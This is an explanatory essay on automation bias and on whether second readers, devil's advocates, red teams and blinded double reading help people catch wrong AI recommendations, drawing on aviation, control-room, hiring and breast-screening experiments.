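# Second readers, devil's advocates and red teams as checks on over-reliance on AI recommendations

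## Why people accept wrong AI recommendations, and what a challenger must change

Many radiologists reading scans, recruiters choosing candidates and officials assessing cases now see a recommendation from an AI system before they decide. A person usually keeps the final say, partly so that someone can catch the system's mistakes. Yet people often accept wrong recommendations, even when the evidence against them is within reach. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to assume nothing is wrong when the system raises no alert, instead of checking other evidence. Some organisations respond by adding a challenger, which is a person, group or language model assigned to check or contest the recommendation before anyone acts on it. Whether this helps depends on why people accept wrong recommendations and on how many correct ones the challenger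 also overturns.

In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on five studies, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes a scenario she gave to students, adapted from an incident in a full flight simulation. A pilot hears a loud bang, smells smoke and finds the aircraft hard to handle. The flight computer flashes a message that engine 1 is on fire and recommends turning it off. The engine gauges, however, show engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. The aircraft has only two engines, so a pilot who obeys the computer without reading the gauges may shut down the good one.

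Turning off engine 1 would be a commission error, which means acting on a wrong recommendation although other evidence contradicts it. An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The pilot would have made one if the computer had shown nothing while engine 2 failed and the pilot had therefore not noticed the failure. Research on AI advice also distinguishes over-reliance, which means accepting wrong recommendations, from under-reliance, which means rejecting right ones. A challenger who reduces over-reliance can easily increase under-reliance.

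### What an imperfect aid gains and loses

People overlook things even without a computer's help, so Skitka's first study compared the same task with and without an aid. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target and pressed buttons whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could miss events and give faulty advice, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

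The flights contained 100 events. The aid gave correct advice on 88, no advice on six and a wrong directive on the remaining six. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events on which it gave no advice, against 0.18 for participants without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although they could have seen that each was wrong by glancing at the instruments. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one person followed none.

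Even so, the aided group did better overall. Skitka's averages are as follows, with the unaided score on the last six events calculated by subtraction.

| Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with correct advice | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong directive | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

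The aid led to about 11 more correct responses where it was right and about six fewer where it was wrong. As Skitka remarks, participants ended up almost exactly as reliable as the aid itself (88%), so they would have scored much the same by always following it. Any remedy therefore has to help people respond correctly to more of the 12 events on which the aid failed, without losing the gains on the other 88.

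Participants relied on the aid even though they underestimated it. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so blind faith does not explain these results well. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for watching the map and the gauges made more errors of both kinds.

### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

A person who follows a wrong directive may never have checked the gauges, or may have checked them and decided that the computer was more likely to be right. A challenger needs only to show the contrary evidence to someone who has not looked, but must persuade someone who has seen it and dismissed it.

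Skitka tested the two explanations with the engine fire and two similar stories, one about a car and one about a nuclear reactor. This time, participants were given all the information instead of having to search for it. The 70 students who judged the engine case read what the computer recommended, what the gauges showed and how often each source was correct, then chose which engine to turn off. Each made 18 choices, with varying reliabilities and distances to an airport. Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges, so a general preference for the computer would have made the average positive. The average was 0.01. Students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and the averages for the car and reactor stories were also close to zero.

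Skitka concludes that people in the flight task failed to look at the gauges, rather than seeing and discounting them. This is encouraging for anyone designing a check, but the evidence is indirect because the students answered hypothetical questions with ample time and exact reliabilities, which people in real cockpits and clinics rarely have. On the simplest reading, a challenger's first task is to show the decision-maker the neglected evidence. Adding a second person does not guarantee this, since two-person crews in another of Skitka's experiments made as many errors as people working alone.

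The scenarios also showed a bias towards action. When one source recommended shutting the reactor down and the other recommended leaving it running, students leaned towards the shutdown whichever source proposed it, and more strongly when inaction threatened public health. A challenger who argues for action may therefore have an advantage unrelated to the quality of the argument.

### The evidence from medicine

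An experiment on breast imaging suggests that trained specialists do only somewhat better than Skitka's student participants. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast-imaging findings. Each image came with a suggested grade, purportedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

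Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion they were given was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists fell from 81.3% to 24.8%. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so even they misgraded most mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

Dratsch and colleagues did not compare these results with the same radiologists' performance without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging noted, so the fall may partly reflect harder images. The AI was also simulated, so *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice.

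A newer experiment, published in *Radiology* in July 2026, provides the missing comparison. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham had ten readers judge 60 mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers the tool failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. These were omission errors by experienced readers. *Automation bias in action*, an abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues that apparently describes the same experiment, reports that the readers had a median of 14 years' experience.

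Eye tracking gave some direct support to the idea that people stop looking. On cancers the tool left unmarked, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it, and their fixations were slightly shorter with AI. These differences are tiny compared with the fall in detection, so reduced looking may be only part of the explanation. The study was also a pilot with ten readers and an unusually high share of AI mistakes.

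False alarms had a different effect. On 14 cancer-free mammograms that the tool wrongly marked, the same readers did better with AI, correctly clearing 39% of them against 21% unaided. Their experience may have protected them. In an experiment on brain scans by Kim and colleagues (2025), *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI marks cut the share of "unremarkable" ratings by inexperienced readers from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers gave that rating 63% of the time with or without the marks. The samples are small, but a senior colleague acting as challenger seems well placed to dismiss a false alarm and much less reliable at finding what the system missed.

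Physicians now also consult language models, which give advice in fluent prose instead of a mark or a grade. *Augmentation or erosion* warns that such assured language may make automation bias more likely, but the studies it identified had not tested this directly. A 2026 review for psychologists, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed automation bias when a language model gave them wrong answers. Whether the prose makes the bias worse is still an open question.

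### Which remedies act on the cause

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with nearly 20,000 participants. They conclude that automation bias is driven mainly by trust in the system and the difficulty of the task, and that professional experience protects against it best, but not completely. High workload and time pressure increase the bias.

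The most popular remedy has been to have the system explain its recommendations. According to Romeo and Conti, explanations often fail to help and sometimes do harm, because people treat the presence of an explanation as a reason to trust the answer. Telling people that they are responsible for the outcome does not seem to help much either. Thomas Dratsch proposed this safeguard, among others, in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. But in a hiring task run by Kupfer and colleagues, stressing responsibility did not significantly change how thoroughly people checked the AI's advice, while warning them that the system could make mistakes did. People who checked more thoroughly also made better decisions.

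Buçinca and colleagues went further and built the effort into the procedure with "cognitive forcing functions", such as making people wait for the AI's answer or commit to their own first. These reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants liked them less. All this fits Skitka's account. The most effective measures get people to examine the case, which people tend to find tiresome.

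Romeo and Conti also report three studies that found no automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people deciding on teachers' contracts followed an algorithm selectively, mainly when its advice matched their stereotypes. Selten and colleagues, who studied police officers, and Bashkirova and Krpan, who studied mental health decisions, likewise gave confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever supports one's existing view, as the main explanation. Romeo and Conti are not fully convinced, pointing out that radiologists in another experiment followed AI advice even while rating it as poor. Still, if the three studies are right about some settings, showing people contrary evidence will not be enough there. The challenger would have to argue against the decision-maker's own opinion as well as the AI's recommendation.

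### How to measure reliance

How often people agree with an AI can be a misleading measure of reliance, because it doesn't show whether they reject the wrong recommendations or the correct ones. Suppose an AI makes 100 yes/no recommendations, 90 of them correct, and two people each accept 90. The first rejects the ten wrong ones and gets all 100 right. The second rejects ten correct ones, accepts all ten wrong ones and gets 80 right.

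Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, examined 22 experiments that tried to do better. About half simply separate over-reliance from under-reliance, using the final decision. That leaves a gap, because a person who ends up with the correct answer may have known it all along. A newer approach records what people think before they see the advice and then looks only at disagreements. It yields two measures:

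- Relative AI reliance counts the cases in which a person starts out wrong, receives correct advice and switches to it.
- Relative self-reliance counts the cases in which a person starts out right, receives wrong advice and keeps to the original answer.

Both require an initial judgment, and 20 of the 22 experiments collected one. This helps measurement, but Buçinca's results show that answering first itself reduces over-reliance, so these experiments may understate how much people over-rely when they see the AI's recommendation first. Nearly all of them also used lay participants, often on tasks outside their expertise.

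Two simpler rates are more useful for judging a challenger: the correction rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that the check reverses, and the false overturn rate, which is the share of right recommendations that it reverses. Studies that publish only the correction rate make almost any challenger look good.

### Where a challenger enters the decision

Three practices recur in the research and in organisations. A second reader judges the same case, either before or after seeing the recommendation. Some systems add arbitration, in which a further reader or panel settles disagreements. A devil's advocate argues against the favoured option, whatever they believe, usually after the recommendation has been made and while the group is still deciding. A decision red team attacks a group's provisional decision and its assumptions before the decision becomes final.

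When a challenger joins the process affects what they can catch. Agudo and colleagues, in another experiment that Romeo and Conti review, found that people who saw the AI's suggestion before forming a view were more likely to go along with wrong ones. Judging the case first avoids that influence, but Cabitza and colleagues found a drawback among doctors: some then stuck to their first answer when the AI disagreed, and others became complacent when it agreed. Joining late has a separate weakness, because a devil's advocate or red team needs something to attack, and an omission error leaves them no recommendation to examine. Unless their instructions treat "nothing found" as a claim to be challenged, they may never look at the cases in which the system flagged nothing.

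### The test: corrections against false overturns

Suppose recommendations are right with probability *a*, and that without a check people would accept all of them. Accuracy is then simply *a*. A check on a yes/no decision gains accuracy each time it reverses a wrong recommendation and loses accuracy each time it reverses a right one:

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × correction rate − *a* × false overturn rate

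A challenger who corrects wrong recommendations at a much higher rate than they overturn right ones can still lower accuracy. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and a challenger corrects 30% of its wrong recommendations and overturns 4% of its right ones. In 1,000 cases, the challenger fixes 30 of the 100 wrong recommendations but spoils 36 of the 900 right ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.4%.

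At the same correction rate, this challenger would have to keep false overturns below about 3.3% to break even. That limit falls as the system improves. If the system is right 99% of the time, the limit is about 0.3%, or three false overturns per 1,000 correct recommendations. A challenger who helps with a mediocre system can therefore do net harm with a good one, even if the challenger's own error rates stay the same.

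The formula makes three simplifying assumptions. It assumes there are only two options, but with more, reversing a wrong recommendation can lead to another wrong answer, so the gain shrinks. It also treats the challenger's verdict as final, though in many organisations the challenger only advises. And it counts every error equally, which is often the least realistic assumption. If all 1,000 recommendations in the example were to send a patient home after a mammogram, the 30 corrections would be cancers found and the 36 false overturns would be healthy women called back for further tests. Most people would accept that exchange despite the lower accuracy. Where a false overturn is much more harmful than a missed error, even a challenger who improves accuracy might do more harm than good.

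Many of the people already in the process reject some bad AI advice on their own, so a challenger deserves credit only for catching what they would have missed. If they check less carefully because they know someone else will look, part of the challenger's work merely replaces theirs.

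## What a second person adds, and when the second person stops checking

The most familiar challenger is a second person who checks the same case. Two nurses work out the same drug dose, two pilots watch the same autopilot, and in many screening programmes two radiologists read each mammogram. Each is meant to catch what the other misses. This works only if they miss different things and both keep checking properly when they know someone else is checking too.

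### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose two people each catch 70% of errors, and one person's misses are unrelated to the other's. Then 9% of errors (30% of 30%) get past both, so together they catch 91%. A third such person would raise the total to 97.3%. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives this example and warns that people who do the same job are rarely so independent.

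To see what dependence costs, let *m* be each person's miss rate and *r* the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both people always miss the same errors. Then

share of errors that both miss = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

The *m*² term is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest is the extra overlap, or covariance. (If a miss scores 1 and a catch scores 0, each person's score has a variance of *m*(1 − *m*), and multiplying this by the correlation gives the covariance.) For two people who each miss 30% of errors, the results are as follows.

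| Correlation between misses | Both miss | At least one catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 80.5% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 75% |
| 1 | 30% | 70% |

One person working alone misses a share *m* of the errors, and a second person reduces that share by (1 − *r*) × *m*(1 − *m*), where *r* is the correlation between their misses. When *r* is 0.5, the second person adds half as much as an independent colleague would.

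The formula counts an error as caught if either person spots it. But in many organisations one person has the final say or the two have to agree, so an error that only one of them noticed may still get through. Where a single flag is enough, false alarms also add up. If two people each wrongly flag 5% of sound cases, independently of each other, together they will flag nearly 10%.

### Why two people miss the same errors

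An AI system can make two checkers more likely to miss the same faults, even if the checkers never meet. Suppose the system marks 80 out of 100 faults, and each checker misses 10% of the marked faults and 60% of the unmarked ones, or 20 faults in total. About eight faults then get past both checkers, nearly all of them unmarked. That is double the four or so that would get past both if their misses were unrelated, even though the correlation between their misses is only 0.25.

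The effect is strongest on the cases where the system fails. Readers in the Nottingham mammography experiment typically caught only 39% of the cancers that their AI tool had failed to mark. By a rough calculation, two readers who both used the tool but were otherwise independent would together catch about 63%, compared with 71% for one reader working without it.

Seeing the first person's verdict can have a similar effect, since the second person may accept a wrong verdict or look only where the first person found something. People who learned the same rules from the same examples will also tend to find the same cases difficult, even if they work separately.

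Social loafing, which means putting less effort into a task because others share responsibility for it, raises each person's miss rate, whether or not the misses overlap. Skitka cites work by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three thought of 75% as many uses for a common object as they did alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes.

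Karau and Williams argue that people loaf when they don't expect their effort to affect an outcome they value. According to Cymek, people loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when their colleague is good at the task, and when their own work merely duplicates someone else's. These conditions often hold when a second person checks a case that a reliable system and a competent colleague have already handled. But people sometimes work harder at familiar tasks when others are present, or to make up for a weak partner.

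Loafing has to be severe to cancel the whole benefit of a second person. If two independent people would each catch 70% of errors alone, each one's rate would have to fall to about 45% before the pair caught only the 70% that one of them would catch working alone. Larger crews are more vulnerable. In a calculation by Sagan in which each added person reduced individual reliability by about 15%, crews of two or three still did better than a single operator, but larger ones eventually did worse.

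### Pairs in the NASA flight task

Skitka tested the idea by repeating her flight simulation with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. There were four flights this time, and the automated aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. In each pair, the pilot handled the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot was supposed to help watch the gauges and the map, but also had to do 75 two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work.

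The experiment also tested training and a visual reminder. In training, some crews learned that they could check the aid's directives against the instruments, others learned that they must, and some also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every directive.

On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives. Neither a second crew member nor the "Verify" prompt made a significant difference to either figure. Crews ordered to verify followed an average of 3.31 wrong directives, not significantly fewer than the 3.84 followed after ordinary training. Only training about the errors themselves had a clear effect, cutting the average to 2.59. Even this training did not reduce omission errors, a result Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reported when they published the experiment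 in a journal. A plausible reason is that a directive gives people an occasion to remember the warning, whereas an unannounced event does not.

This result rules out the full benefit expected from two independent checkers, but not a modest one. If a person alone follows 3.25 of six wrong directives, two independent people who could each stop a mistake would let through only about 1.8. With 48 crews in each group, a difference that large would almost certainly have shown up, but a benefit of half an error could easily have gone unnoticed.

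The experiment's design also made it hard for the co-pilots to help. They had other work to do, and if they spotted a problem they had to tell the pilot in time. If the pilot obeyed a directive at once, it was too late for the co-pilot to intervene. Many real second checkers also have other duties and no power to stop a decision, but the experiment is weaker evidence about those who can.

A companion experiment at NASA's Ames research centre used pilots instead of students, and pilots working in pairs also made these errors. Skitka notes that the experiment had no comparable group of pilots working alone, so it shows that two-pilot crews can still show automation bias, but not whether the second pilot reduced it.

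### Loafing in a simulated control room

Skitka counted errors but not how often people looked at the instruments, so her results cannot show whether loafing was to blame. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) measured the checking directly. Its 36 participants, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. An automated system reported 144 times on the state of a reaction chamber and how it would respond. Participants could verify each report by clicking to reveal two raw readings. Meanwhile, they also did mental arithmetic to order chemicals and opened and closed valves to change coolant.

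Some participants were solely responsible for the task. Others learned that the person at the next workstation was monitoring the same automation, and that only the pair's joint result would count. People working alone fully checked an average of 112 reports, while people with a partner checked 85. Pairs reached 125 when a report counted as checked if at least one partner had checked it, which was not significantly more than the 112 for people working alone. Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing could completely cancel the benefit of a second person.

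That conclusion seems a little too strong. If both partners had checked as diligently as people working alone, and independently of each other, they would have covered about 137 reports. The pairs achieved roughly half of that possible gain, and a study with 36 participants can't show that the gain they did achieve was really zero. It is more worrying that people with partners checked slightly less as the session went on, while people working alone checked slightly more. Most of the pairs' advantage disappeared after the first two of the 12 blocks. The automation never made a mistake during the session, which is realistic for a good system but means that the experiment measured how often people checked, not how often they caught errors.

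Cymek's follow-up, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), included failures for participants to find and split those with partners into two groups. One group expected only their team's performance to be evaluated, and the other expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment.

People working in pairs who expected no individual feedback made significantly fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even counting the failures both partners found, these pairs did no better than one person. When partners expected individual feedback, each did about as well as someone working alone, and the pair did better than one person.

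The formula gives some idea of what went wrong in the teams without feedback. If partners' misses are independent, a 25% fall in each person's catches cancels the benefit of a second person only when someone working alone would catch at least 89% of failures. If people working alone would catch fewer than that, the partners must also have been missing the same failures. The feedback result is more useful either way. With the same task, automation and number of people, changing the feedback people expected on their own work was enough to make the second person worthwhile.

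### When two inspectors did better than one

In both control-room studies, people monitored automation while doing other work. Cymek later tested pairs on a single inspection task, with more encouraging results. Participants searched images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E while ignoring the similar letter F. The images were blurred until the participant moved a sharpening tool over them with the mouse, so the software could record how much of each image people examined and for how long. Of the 320 images, 10% contained a target, and a coloured frame put participants under mild time pressure.

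The first experiment, with 60 people in the final analysis, was blinded, so second inspectors did not see what the first had marked. The second experiment, with 57, was unblinded. Second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner but were scripted. The script marked every target correctly for the first three quarters of the session and none in the last quarter, which left nine targets for the second inspector to find.

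| Targets found, out of nine | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded (average per quarter) | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.10 | 6.38 |
| Unblinded (last quarter) | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |

Pairs found far more targets than people working alone in both experiments. In the blinded one, pairs found 71% of targets, compared with 40% for a single inspector. They slightly exceeded the 65% expected from two inspectors working independently and showed no sign of loafing. Pairs averaged more false alarms across the session, 3.0 against 1.6, but found about 11 more of the 36 targets. Where a miss is worse than a false alarm, the extra detections easily justify the extra false alarms.

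In the unblinded experiment, being first or second changed how people worked. First inspectors, whose marks would go to someone else, spent an average of 8.9 seconds on each image, compared with 7.0 seconds for second inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. First and second inspectors differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from people working alone. Second inspectors were also much more reluctant to add their own marks. They made 0.4 false alarms each, compared with 1.6 for people working alone and 3.8 for first inspectors.

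These results count against the idea that adding a second person is generally useless, but they depend on how Cymek calculated the pairs' scores. The partners worked separately on unconnected computers, and she counted a target as found if either had marked it. Neither could remove the other's correct marks or talk them out of one. The scores therefore show what two people can find between them, but a real team will not always act on everything its members find.

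Several things could explain the contrast with the control room. Cymek suspects that doing several tasks at once encourages people to leave a shared one to their partner, and the NASA co-pilots also had a second task. The difficulty of the search may also have mattered. Someone who finds only 40% of targets has good reason to expect a colleague to miss some too, so the work doesn't feel redundant. People checking a highly reliable AI system will seldom have that experience. They are more like the control room participants, whose automation was nearly always right, so a second look rarely changed anything.

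### Groups that have to agree

Many organisations have people discuss a case and decide jointly, instead of counting either person's objection. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, tested this with 326 online workers who predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants saw each defendant's profile and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring algorithm that several American states have used. Ninety-three people decided alone. The others formed 92 groups of two or three, who discussed each case in a chatroom until everyone agreed.

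The groups relied on the algorithm more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. Discussion lowered both the correction rate (the share of wrong predictions rejected), from 47% to 32%, and the false overturn rate (the share of right predictions rejected), from 37% to 24%. These changes roughly cancelled out. Groups were right 57.8% of the time and individuals 55.3%, which was not a significant difference.

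Accuracy barely changed, partly because COMPAS was right on only 56.7% of the cases in the pool, so following it more often neither helped nor hurt much. With a much better algorithm, the groups' greater deference might have improved their decisions. But a group that catches fewer of the system's mistakes than one person does is a poor safeguard against them.

The chat logs suggest how this happened. Every discussion opened with the algorithm's prediction, posted by a "risk analysis bot", and some groups took it as their starting point. Others used it to break ties. One participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." When two people disagree about a case, it probably deserves a closer look, but these groups deferred to the algorithm they were supposed to be judging.

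Discussion had some benefits. Groups were more confident than individuals when they correctly rejected a wrong prediction (an average of 4.09 against 3.81 on a five-point scale). Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate on Black defendants than on white ones, while the gap for groups was only 1.8 points. Chiang and colleagues found that groups whose members approached such cases differently relied on the algorithm less but were no more accurate.

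In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked online workers to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. Some also saw a second opinion beside the AI's recommendation, but they did not have to reach agreement with anyone. In two experiments, with 428 and 516 participants, a second opinion on every case reduced over-reliance on the AI but increased under-reliance, especially when it often contradicted the AI. In the first experiment, it did not significantly improve accuracy, and people took longer to decide. It made little difference whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or from another AI.

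Lu and colleagues attributed the problem to second opinions that often disagreed with the AI when it was right. In a third experiment, with 336 participants, people could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once relied less on wrong recommendations without rejecting more right ones, but only when the second opinions agreed with the AI fairly often. This result is promising but limited, because it covers only people who chose to ask, and someone who sees no reason to doubt a wrong recommendation won't ask for help.

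### What the second person should see

Blinding protects independence, because people can't copy a verdict they haven't seen, and it can also protect effort. Cymek describes an earlier pair of experiments with Manzey in which people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second inspectors who could not see their partner's ratings checked as thoroughly as people working alone. Those who received ratings from a highly reliable partner checked much less, and they did not put the effort they saved into the other task that was theirs alone. Pairs still found more defects than individuals in both experiments.

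The first checker's apparent reliability seems to strongly affect how carefully the second person checks. In an experiment by Conte and Jacobs, people who proofread a document after a very reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, while people who followed a less reliable colleague did not. Bertović told some inspectors of copper components that their partner was highly experienced, but they could see that the partner had found only 66% of the flaws, and they searched as well as the other inspectors. If people judge the first checker by the performance they observe, an AI system that is nearly always right will encourage more loafing than a mediocre one, regardless of any instructions about its limits.

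In the image-search experiments, however, pairs did about equally well with and without blinding, and unblinded second inspectors raised very few false alarms. Blinded readers also produce disagreements that somebody has to settle. The case for blinding is strongest where second checkers are busy, the first verdict is usually right and missed errors have serious consequences.

The second person can also be kept from seeing the first person's verdict, the AI's recommendation, or both. Hiding only the verdict leaves both people exposed to the same wrong advice. One alternative is to show the AI's output to only one reader. A pair with one aided and one unaided reader would catch about 82% of the cancers that the Nottingham tool failed to mark, if their misses were otherwise independent, compared with 63% for two aided readers. But the unaided reader would lose the tool's help on the cancers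 it did mark, and none of these experiments tested the arrangement.

### Judging the case before seeing the advice

A less drastic option is to show everyone the recommendation only after they have recorded their own judgment. This is one of the cognitive forcing functions that Buçinca and colleagues tested in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the approach to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists, take a "diagnostic time-out" or have to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Each step interrupts the habit of accepting the first plausible answer.

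There is fairly good evidence that assessing a case before seeing the AI's advice reduces over-reliance. *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of clinical imaging, found that people who did this followed wrong AI advice less often, in line with earlier work. The effect on overall accuracy is less impressive. Green and Chen, cited in *Who Goes First?*, found only marginal gains from asking people to record a prediction first. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) cites another comparison that found no significant difference in accuracy between judging first and seeing the AI first.

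One likely reason is that people who have already committed to a judgment resist good advice as well as bad. *From Evidence to Decision* reviews studies in which experts who made their own judgment first used the AI less, even when it was more accurate than they were.

Forcing people to think also works better on some people than on others. In *To Trust or to Think*, it disproportionately benefited people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing techniques failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly among people with a low need for cognition. Such techniques may therefore be least helpful to the people most inclined to accept a recommendation without thinking.

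Second readers may be less likely to over-rely on AI when the evidence is easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. A second reader who receives the relevant gauge reading, scan or document along with the recommendation has less reason to skip the check than one who has to find it.

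Recording judgments first has a further advantage when two people check the same case. If each records an answer before seeing the other's, the organisation can compare their answers on cases where the truth later emerges, work out the miss rate and the correlation, and estimate what the second person adds. If it keeps only the final, agreed decision, it can't distinguish two diligent readers from one reader with a passive colleague.

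*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a procedure of this kind for accountants. Before the software reveals a language model's output, the accountant has to record an estimate, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100%. The effect of this step is untested, and the paper leaves open whether recording an estimate first would reduce harmful reliance or just anchor accountants to their own mistakes.

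### Feedback and a record of who checked

The most direct remedy for loafing is to make each person's work visible. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, expecting individual feedback was enough to restore normal checking. This is consistent with the unblinded image search, where the first inspectors knew a colleague would see their marks and worked at least as hard as people working alone. An organisation can give such feedback only if it knows which errors each person missed, so it has to wait for outcomes or plant test cases, as airport security does when it inserts fake threats into X-ray images of luggage.

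General appeals to responsibility have a weaker record. They had little effect in Kupfer and colleagues' hiring task. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found a similar result in airline-style simulations, where the automation made errors and the pilots used computerised displays. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of whether they had been made accountable, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this may only be because careful pilots tend to feel accountable.

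How carefully people check seems to depend on whether they expect someone to find out how well they did individually. A joint sign-off does little to make them expect this, because two signatures don't show who looked at what. Asking people afterwards is also unreliable. When the pilots described their decisions to Mosier and colleagues, they often "remembered" seeing cues they had expected but that weren't there. A log kept at the time is better evidence. The Berlin control-room software recorded every click, so the researchers could see which readings each person had opened before accepting what the automation reported.

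## Double reading with AI in breast screening

Breast screening services keep records that most other kinds of work lack. Many services with two readers store both opinions on every mammogram and follow a fixed rule when the readers disagree. It also tends to become clear later whether the readers were right. Some women whose mammograms were judged normal develop symptoms of cancer before their next appointment (known as interval cancers), and others are diagnosed at the next screening round, which in the UK is three years later. Researchers can go back to the earlier mammograms in both groups and see who flagged them, so they can count even the errors on which every reader agreed.

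This makes screening the best-measured example of a second reader, and the best place to study what happens when one reader is an AI system. The largest recent studies recorded both the software's accuracy and how people responded to its assessments.

Double reading varies between services even without AI. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, describe five British services. Three arbitrated only when the two readers disagreed. The other two arbitrated whenever either reader wanted to recall a woman for further tests, even if both did. In four of the five, the second reader could see the first reader's opinion.

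Arbitration is also hard. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, reviewed 815 disagreements between human readers at one unit over two years. The arbitration panel recalled 312 of the women, about 40 of whom had cancer.

### Four routes for one mammogram

If the first radiologist to read a mammogram overlooks a faint distortion that is an early cancer, what happens next depends on how the screening service arranges its readers.

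With two human readers, another radiologist examines the same images. If this reader also sees nothing, the woman is cleared and nobody looks at the images again. If this reader spots the distortion, the two readers disagree and the case goes to arbitration.

When AI replaces the second reader, the software draws a box around anything on the mammogram above a set level of suspicion. If it marks a distortion that the first radiologist judged normal, the case goes to arbitration, where the arbitrators see both opinions and can side with either. If it marks nothing, the woman is not recalled, and only one person has looked at her mammogram.

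When AI reads first, a radiologist receives the images with the AI's boxes already on them and can keep or delete these boxes or add others. In the version that researchers have tested most closely, this radiologist alone makes the final decision.

When AI is an extra reader, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual without seeing the software's output. If they decide not to recall the woman but the software has flagged her, a panel of senior readers reviews the mammogram again with the software's marks visible. This arrangement can add recalls but not cancel them, and by itself it adds work.

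### Replacing the second reader

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested replacing the second reader with AI. They used mammograms, mostly taken in 2016, from 45,602 women at two London centres. For each woman, they paired the original first reader's opinion with either the original second reader's or that of an AI tool. Google made the tool and employs several of the co-authors, though a British public research body funded the study.

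Earlier studies had mostly simulated arbitration, but Warren and colleagues had people do it. Whenever a centre's rule called for arbitration, two readers from a pool of 22 examined the case together and decided whether to recall the woman. They did this 8,732 times. The results after arbitration were as follows.

| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers caught) | 48.0% | 49.2% |
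| Specificity (share of healthy women not recalled) | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Women recalled | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Screening reads by people | 91,204 | 45,602 |
| Arbitrations | 3,449 | 5,283 |

The study tested whether AI was no more than five percentage points worse than a human second reader on sensitivity and specificity, and the results were well within that margin. The plausible range for the difference in sensitivity ran from 0.7 points worse to 3.2 points better, which supports the claim that AI is about as good as a human second reader, but not that it is better.

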